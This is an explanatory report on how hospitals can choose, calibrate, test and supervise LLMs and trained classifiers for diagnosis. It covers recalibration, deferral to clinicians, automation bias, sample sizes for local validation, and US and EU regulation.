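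A hospital can reduce this variation by removing the randomness, but the model may still give the same wrong answer every time. Results will also still vary between prompts. In the hemorrhage study, rewording the instructions and adding examples changed the number of false alarms at the same threshold by about a hundred. A threshold chosen for one prompt and model version is therefore unsafe to use with a different prompt or version.

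### Recalibration on local cases

Recalibration keeps the model as it is and learns a correction from labelled cases. The simplest method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Here $p$ is the original probability and $p'$ the corrected one. The number $b$ moves all the probabilities up or down, which can fix a wrong base rate. The number $a$ spreads them out or pulls them together. If $a$ is positive, patients stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

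In *MedJev*, recalibration lowered the ECE for deaths in hospital from 0.286 to 0.007. The original error equals the average stated risk (31.2%) minus the actual death rate (2.6%), so the model must have overestimated the risk in essentially every bin. An ECE of 0.007 is easy to reach when so few patients die, since predicting 2.6% for everyone would do even better. Unlike that constant prediction, the recalibrated model still ranks patients by risk, and its probabilities are now realistic.

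Trained classifiers can also need recalibration. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children that combines an LLM with a trained model. It had an AUROC of 98.2 on patients in Regensburg, but its probabilities were too extreme, with a calibration slope ($a$ in the formula) of 0.51. If $b$ is close to zero, a stated risk of 5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 18%, and 95% to about 82%. A doctor who sent children home at a stated risk of 5% would miss far more cases than expected. In an exploratory analysis, recalibration produced what the paper calls an "apparent" improvement in fit.

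Isotonic regression is a more flexible method that replaces the formula with a series of steps that never go down as the original probability rises. According to *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026), it can work better than Platt scaling when there are many labelled cases. But each step gives the same probability to patients with different original scores, which can weaken the ranking. This happened with dementia in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026), where Platt scaling corrected the probabilities just as well and kept the AUROC.

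Recalibrating a prompted LLM's stated confidence means fitting only two numbers, which takes far fewer labelled patients than training a classifier, so it is a realistic option for a hospital. Some of those patients must have the disease, however. With only eight cases, as in the Chinese autism group, the hospital couldn't tell whether a stated 30% meant an actual risk of 10% or 50%.

### Passing doubtful cases to a human

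The simplest deferral rule accepts the model's label if its confidence reaches a threshold and sends every other case to a person. The rule's performance is measured by coverage (the share of cases the software keeps) and accuracy among those cases.

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, tested a stricter rule on a fine-tuned encoder's labels for multilingual orthopedic notes. The software kept a label only if the encoder's confidence was at least 60%, the note contained symptoms that fitted the category, and the text had no language problems such as mixed scripts. The counts for 5,000 notes follow from the published figures:

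| | Correct label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the software | 3,051 | 564 | 3,615 |
| Passed to a human | 524 | 861 | 1,385 |
| All notes | 3,575 | 1,425 | 5,000 |

The software kept its labels for 72.3% of the notes and sent the rest for review. Accuracy was 71.5% for all notes and 84.4% for those it kept, so about one in six of the labels that nobody would review was still wrong. The rule for selecting notes to review worked well, since 62% of the notes it selected had a wrong label. A rule based on confidence alone reached 80.2% accuracy when it kept 75% of the notes, so the extra checks probably helped a little.

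These figures may not describe the encoder's usual performance. Ali and colleagues report 87.9% accuracy on the full test set and say they drew the 5,000 notes from it at random. Chance would change the accuracy of a sample that large by about one point, but the gap is 16 points, so something else must differ between the two tests. The study shows how deferral works, but the exact gains it reports are doubtful.

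Deferral also helps only if the reviewer catches the errors. Ali and colleagues illustrate the benefit using an untested assumption that reviewers would correct 70% of the errors. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites several studies in which clinicians relied too much on AI advice even when it was wrong.

In the German study of brain scan referrals, Boschenriedter and colleagues suggested letting the encoder choose only one of the nine scan types, the routine brain scan with contrast, and only when its confidence was high. A radiologist would choose the scan for all other patients. Routine scans made up 218 of the 410 referrals, so this could save a lot of work.

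For that scan type, the encoder had a precision of 89% and a recall of 91%, which Boschenriedter and colleagues judged too low for clinical use. The rates imply that it assigned about 223 referrals to the routine scan, and that about 25 of those patients needed one of the eight less common scans instead. Those 25 are about 13% of all patients who needed a less common scan, and no radiologist would look at their referrals if these assignments were automated. Automating only the most confident cases might reduce the number of errors, but the study reports no results for such a cutoff.

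### Confident misses

Sending low-confidence cases to a human can fail for a rare category even when the model is perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 20 of 1,000 patients, the ideal classifier is at least 92.5% confident in "no disease" for every patient. A rule that refers cases with less than 90% confidence would therefore refer none, and the classifier would miss all 20 patients who have the disease.

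Basing deferral on the probability of the dangerous disease, rather than on confidence in the chosen label, would fix the problem in this example. With the 2% threshold, staff would review 212 patients to catch 16 of the 20 cases. By the cost formula, this is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

A model's calibration can be much worse for rare categories than for common ones. Lechuga López (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested deferral on intensive care patients who could have several conditions at once. For some conditions, especially those with few cases, the models gave low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones. Deferring the uncertain cases to a human can then make performance substantially worse, because it removes correct predictions and keeps the mistakes.

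The usual summary scores can hide poor calibration in individual categories. If a category accounts for 1% of a model's answers and its confidence there is 60 points too high, that adds only 0.006 to the overall expected calibration error (ECE). A hospital would have to draw a separate reliability diagram for each category that matters, and it won't have enough cases to do this for the rarest ones.

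A confidence score also can't correct a wrong diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues point out that it only selects among existing answers, while passing the case to a second source can change the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 18.6% of ultra-rare cases right, so even a perfect confidence score could only pick out those cases, and the other patients would need a specialist, a different model or another test.

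## How should a hospital choose, test and supervise a model?

A hospital that has a table of measurements, or hundreds of labelled cases in each category that matters, should usually train a classifier. A hospital with free text and few labels should start with a prompted LLM. Either model needs to be tested on local patients, and for a rare disease that test requires more true cases than many hospitals see in a year. Review by doctors is only a limited safeguard, because doctors often accept wrong advice and have nothing to check when the model misses a case.

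### Choosing between the models

If the answer could be any disease, the hospital needs an LLM. If the answer comes from a fixed list, the choice depends partly on the list's length. A prompt can hold a few dozen categories and their definitions, and GPT-5.4 handled 89 in the German stroke registry. For a thousand or more discharge codes, models trained on the hospital's own past codes have performed better. An LLM also suits definitions that change every few months, because staff can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon.

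The hospital should count its labelled cases separately for each category. Fewer than about 25 is usually too few to train a classifier, unless doctors always word the diagnosis the same way. For such a category, an LLM or even a list of search terms is a better start. With several hundred cases, training a classifier is usually worthwhile. Between those numbers, published results are too mixed to predict whether a classifier or an LLM will do better, so the hospital should try both.

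Boosted trees suit tables of measurements, and trained image classifiers suit images. At the Korean children's hospital, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got 35% of triage levels right before fine-tuning, whereas assigning every child to level 3 would have got 45% right. Fine-tuning improved the model a lot, but boosted trees still did better.

The harm from a missed diagnosis matters more for setting the decision threshold than for choosing a model. It still somewhat favors tree-based models and encoders, because an LLM's stated probabilities usually need recalibration before a hospital can apply a threshold to them.

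If patient data can't leave the hospital, the hospital can't use most commercial LLMs. It can still use trained classifiers and open-weight LLMs. Open-weight LLMs don't always need a data center. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned and ran their 8-billion-parameter model on one workstation with a single graphics card.

### Using both

A hospital can run both a classifier and an LLM on each patient and raise an alert if either model flags the patient, or only if both do. Suppose each model finds 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients, their errors are independent, and 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease.

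| Rule | Cases found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Either model flags | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Both models flag | 64 | 25 | 72% |

Real models make some of the same errors, for instance when a note omits the key symptom, so the actual gains will be smaller. Lowering one model's threshold also finds more cases, and it costs less than adding a second model under the "either" rule. The hospital should check that the second model finds more cases than a lower threshold would at the same number of false alarms.

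A hospital can also use an LLM and a classifier together. The LLM can turn notes into columns, such as "family history of stroke: yes", and boosted trees can combine those with the measurements. The LLM can also label past notes to train a small model, or classify only the categories with too few cases to train a classifier. If both models classify the same case and disagree, the hospital can send it to a person.

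### What it costs to run

Tree-based models and small encoders cost almost nothing to run. An LLM costs more, but usually not enough to determine which model a hospital should choose. In the study at Weill Cornell, Gemini used about 17,600 tokens per emergency visit. At that rate, 100,000 visits a year would use 1.76 billion tokens, which would cost $1,760 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, or $17,600 at $10.

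Staff time can easily cost more. If 1% of those 100,000 patients have the disease, a model that finds 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of other patients raises 5,850 alerts. Reading them at five minutes each takes about 490 hours. Labelling also takes time, unless routine records already contain the labels. To find 25 cases of a category that applies to 1% of patients, staff would need to read about 2,500 notes, which would take about 210 hours at the same pace.

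### How many patients a local test needs

The number of true cases in a test determines how precisely it measures recall. To estimate a recall of $r$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

true cases. For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 points, this gives

$$n = \frac{3.84 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} \approx 138$$

If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to test about 13,800 consecutive patients to collect 138 cases. It also has to establish each patient's correct diagnosis, which would take 1,150 hours at five minutes per record. With a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the hospital needs only 35 cases, or about 3,500 patients, but it then can't tell a recall of 82% from one of 98%.

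A supplier's model may miss about one case in ten even if it missed none of the 30 cases in a small test. If a model misses a share $m$ of cases, the probability that it misses none of 30 is $(1-m)^{30}$, which is still 5% when $m$ is 9.5%.

Comparing two models can take even more cases. When both classify the same patients, only the cases on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose the first model finds ten cases that the second misses, and the second finds four that the first misses. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so these 14 disagreements don't establish that the first model is better.

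### Enriched samples

Few hospitals can check 13,800 records, so most will use an enriched sample, which has a larger share of true cases than the hospital's patient population. A team might collect 138 known cases and add 138 patients without the disease. Recall depends only on the true cases, so the team can measure it as precisely with this sample as with the full series.

Precision depends on how common the disease is. In the enriched sample, a model with 90% recall and 95% specificity would flag about 124 of the 138 cases and 7 patients without the disease, so 95% of its alerts would be correct. In a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease, 15% of the same model's alerts would be correct. The team should therefore measure recall and specificity on the enriched sample, then use them with the hospital's real prevalence to calculate precision. The table shows this calculation for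 10,000 patients.

| Patients with the disease | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% | 1 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% | 50 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 200 |

At 1% prevalence, staff deal with 5.5 false alarms for each case found, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Improving specificity helps far more than improving recall at this prevalence. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would make 48% of alerts correct, while raising recall from 90% to 95% would make 16% correct. The hospital can also raise the prevalence by running the model only on patients with a relevant symptom, but it then has to measure specificity again in that group.

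An enriched sample can distort recall and specificity too if the team picks patients badly. Searching the records for the name of the disease leaves out patients whose doctors never wrote it down, who are probably the hardest to detect. Healthy outpatients are too easy a comparison group for a model that will be used in an emergency department. The team should draw the patients without the disease at random from those the model will be used on.

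### Do doctors catch the model's mistakes?

On average, doctors diagnose slightly better with an LLM than without one. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 42 studies that compared the two, with a pooled effect of 0.22 in Hedges' g (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation $s$, with a small correction for sample size:

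$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{with LLM}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}}{s}$$

If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.22 is a gain of about 4 points. The average doctor with an LLM would score at about the 59th percentile of doctors without one. The first version of the analysis, by Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), covered 15 studies and reported nearly the same effect, 0.20. Most of the trials in the newer version were preprints or used simulated cases, so the effect in a busy clinic could differ.

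A small average gain can hide larger losses when the LLM is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an LLM's output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

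The physicians with error-free advice chose the correct diagnosis 90.5% of the time, and those with flawed advice 76.1%. Only half of the second group's recommendations were wrong, so if the correct ones did no harm, accuracy on the cases with wrong advice must have been about 29 points lower than in the first group. Consulting the LLM was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. No group worked without an LLM, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

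*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without help from an assistant built on GPT-4o. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Their three suggested diagnoses included the correct one 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% of the time without it.

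When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for doctors who couldn't see it. Much of the agreement with wrong advice therefore came from cases that misled both doctors and the assistant. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), although it is in the same direction as the result of the Pakistani trial. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

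Physicians seem to defer more to an AI recommendation when they see it before forming their own view, according to research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to record a diagnosis before the software shows its own, though this would probably reduce the time the software saves. In a trial reported by RheumNow, an LLM tool called Prof. Valmed cut the average time to a diagnosis from 206 to 94 seconds. The doctors' confidence was already higher than their accuracy without the tool, and it rose further with it.

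*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more encouraging result from real consultations. Researchers trained a classifier to tell from a doctor's notes whether the doctor had the chatbot's help. It did hardly better than chance, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

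### A wrong label can be seen

A doctor can at least disagree with a wrong label, but studies of medical images differ on how often doctors do. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

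That experiment made wrong suggestions hard to resist, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms had no visible effect on very experienced readers, who rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable with or without them. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without false alarms, but only 23% with them.

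Some doctors may be more skeptical of software than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined second readers, who see the first reader's opinion of a mammogram before making the final decision. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if it came from AI as if it came from a person. But final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (81% against 85%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

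A hospital can expect experienced specialists to reject some of a model's wrong labels, especially false alarms in their own field. It should expect junior staff, who are the most likely to want the model's help, to reject far fewer.

### A missing alert cannot

When a model misses a case, the doctor gets no alert and has no particular reason to look again. *MDEF-AI* proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to take the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. The paper argues that this tendency gets more dangerous as users trust a system more, because they then treat the absence of an alert as stronger evidence.

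Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the effect with ten experienced readers from the British breast screening program. They judged 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these images.

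On the 14 normal mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Taib and colleagues take this as a sign that readers can dismiss false alarms. But the readers may instead have been more reluctant to mark any mammogram as suspicious in the second round, which would also explain part of the lost sensitivity. The study can't separate the two explanations because all ten readers worked without AI first.

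The researchers also chose the test cases so that two-thirds of the mammograms showed cancer and the tool missed 14 of those 40 cancers. The results therefore show what happens when the tool misses a cancer, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

Lowering the tool's threshold would reduce the misses but give readers more work. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers needed a median of 25 seconds for a case with no marks and 34 seconds for one with four or more. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* tested a stricter arrangement, in which no doctor looks at images that the software classifies as negative. Sensitivity fell for two of the three diseases. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the loss for diabetic eye disease with little extra reading, but it recovered little for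 macular degeneration, even though doctors had to read many more images.

Missed cases are also hard to count. In the example with 1% prevalence, 9,415 of 10,000 patients get no alert, and ten of those have the disease. If staff check a random 1,000 of them, they will find about one missed case. If they find exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of missed cases runs from less than one to about 52. The 90 cases the model found could therefore be anywhere from 63% to nearly 100% of all cases. It is more efficient to check which patients without an alert got the diagnosis in the following weeks, though this leaves out anyone whose disease was never found.

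If a model replaces an existing check, such as nurses screening every patient for sepsis, it can add misses that nobody notices. For a dangerous disease, this is a strong reason to add the model to existing checks and keep those checks for patients without an alert.

### What US rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. The law exempts software that meets four conditions, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing it, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis of each recommendation.

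The guidance isn't legally binding, but its examples show where the FDA draws the line.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Looks for disease in a scan or a photograph of the skin | Device |
| Analyzes records and raises an alert for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Analyzes hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration | Device |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device |
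| Predicts future heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a doctor to review | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |

The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software of the last kind that presents only one diagnosis, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. The FDA's position depends on what the software does, so an LLM prompted to warn of sepsis is a device, just as boosted trees used for the same task would be.

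The FDA considers that software that issues urgent alerts can't meet the fourth condition, partly because of automation bias. The agency notes that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no prompt appeared, and that it increases when they have no time to weigh other information.

That condition could also be difficult for a commercial LLM to meet. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, and describe the data in enough detail for doctors to judge whether the data represent their own patients. It also recommends that the output point out missing information. In one of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition partly because doctors can't see which variables mattered most. A supplier that builds on someone else's LLM may know little about that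 model's training data, but it can still describe its own prompt and validation study.

### What EU rules require

EU Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices covers software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis. In the text adopted in 2017, software that informs diagnostic decisions normally belongs to class IIa, or to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An outside body has to assess products in all these classes before they go on sale. A hospital that makes a device for its own use can avoid some of these requirements. Among other conditions, it needs a suitable quality management system and has to justify why no product on the market would work as well.

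A company or hospital that turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool can take on the duties of a medical device manufacturer. A doctor asking the chatbot about a patient doesn't by itself make it a medical device, because its manufacturer may not intend it for diagnosis.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. In its original text, these include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients. Manufacturers have to manage risks, control the quality of their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically requires that those overseeing it be able to stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use such a system have to follow its instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and monitor how it works.

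Most of these duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the deadline for the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage, to December 2, 2027. A later deadline, August 2028, is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

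The 2026 changes affect the AI Act's requirements as well as their timing. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, lists the removal of double regulation among these changes. A hospital buying a diagnostic device should therefore ask the supplier which AI Act duties still apply in addition to medical device law.

### What a study or supplier should report

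TRIPOD-LLM is a checklist for studies of LLMs in medicine, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Fourteen of the main items apply to every study, and the others depend on the design and task. Researchers should identify the exact model, describe the prompts and settings, and explain how they measured performance on the specific task, including who judged the answers and by what rules. TRIPOD-LLM extends TRIPOD+AI, a similar checklist for prediction models, so a hospital comparing an LLM with a trained classifier can use the two together.

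The checklist covers reporting and sets no minimum score, so a study can follow it fully and still describe a poor model. It is still useful for choosing a product, because a supplier's written answers to its questions make it easy to spot several problems from the studies discussed earlier, such as an unclear split between training and test data or labels assigned by people who could see a model's answers. The hospital should also ask for the number of true cases behind each recall figure, since a rare category may have had only five or ten.

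### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the model version, prompt and threshold tested. The hospital decides when to change a trained classifier or open-weight LLM that runs on its own computers, but the vendor of a commercial LLM can replace or withdraw a version. The contract with the vendor should therefore name the version, require notice of any change, and allow a period in which the hospital can run both the old and new versions.

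Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists may overlook a change in the software's performance after an update. Clauser recommends testing it regularly on a separate set of cases that represents the hospital's own patients.

A hospital that monitors only the number of alerts can miss a large drop in recall. Suppose that it tests 1,000 patients a month and ten of them have the disease. The model with 90% recall and 95% specificity raises about 59 alerts a month, and the number will usually vary by chance between 44 and 73. If recall drops to 50%, the model finds five cases instead of nine, but the average falls only to about 55 alerts, which is well within that range.

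A stored set of 138 true cases would reveal the problem at once, because the number found would fall from about 124 to 69. It can also detect smaller changes. If a new version missed 17 cases that the old one found and found three that the old one missed, recall would fall from 90% to 80%. Two equally good versions would split those 20 cases this unevenly less than 1% of the time.

LLMs can change some answers between runs even without an update, so before testing a new version, the hospital should run the old one twice on the same cases and count the labels that change. If the new version changes many more labels than that, a clinician should read the changed cases, starting with the dangerous diagnoses. The team also needs to repeat the test on patients without the disease and set the threshold again.

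Retesting a model on stored cases can detect changes in the model but not changes in the hospital. A new note template, a different laboratory method or a new group of patients can lower the model's accuracy in practice while its score on the stored cases stays the same. The hospital therefore has to keep adding recent cases, including missed cases discovered later, and should not use any of them to improve the prompt or train the classifier.
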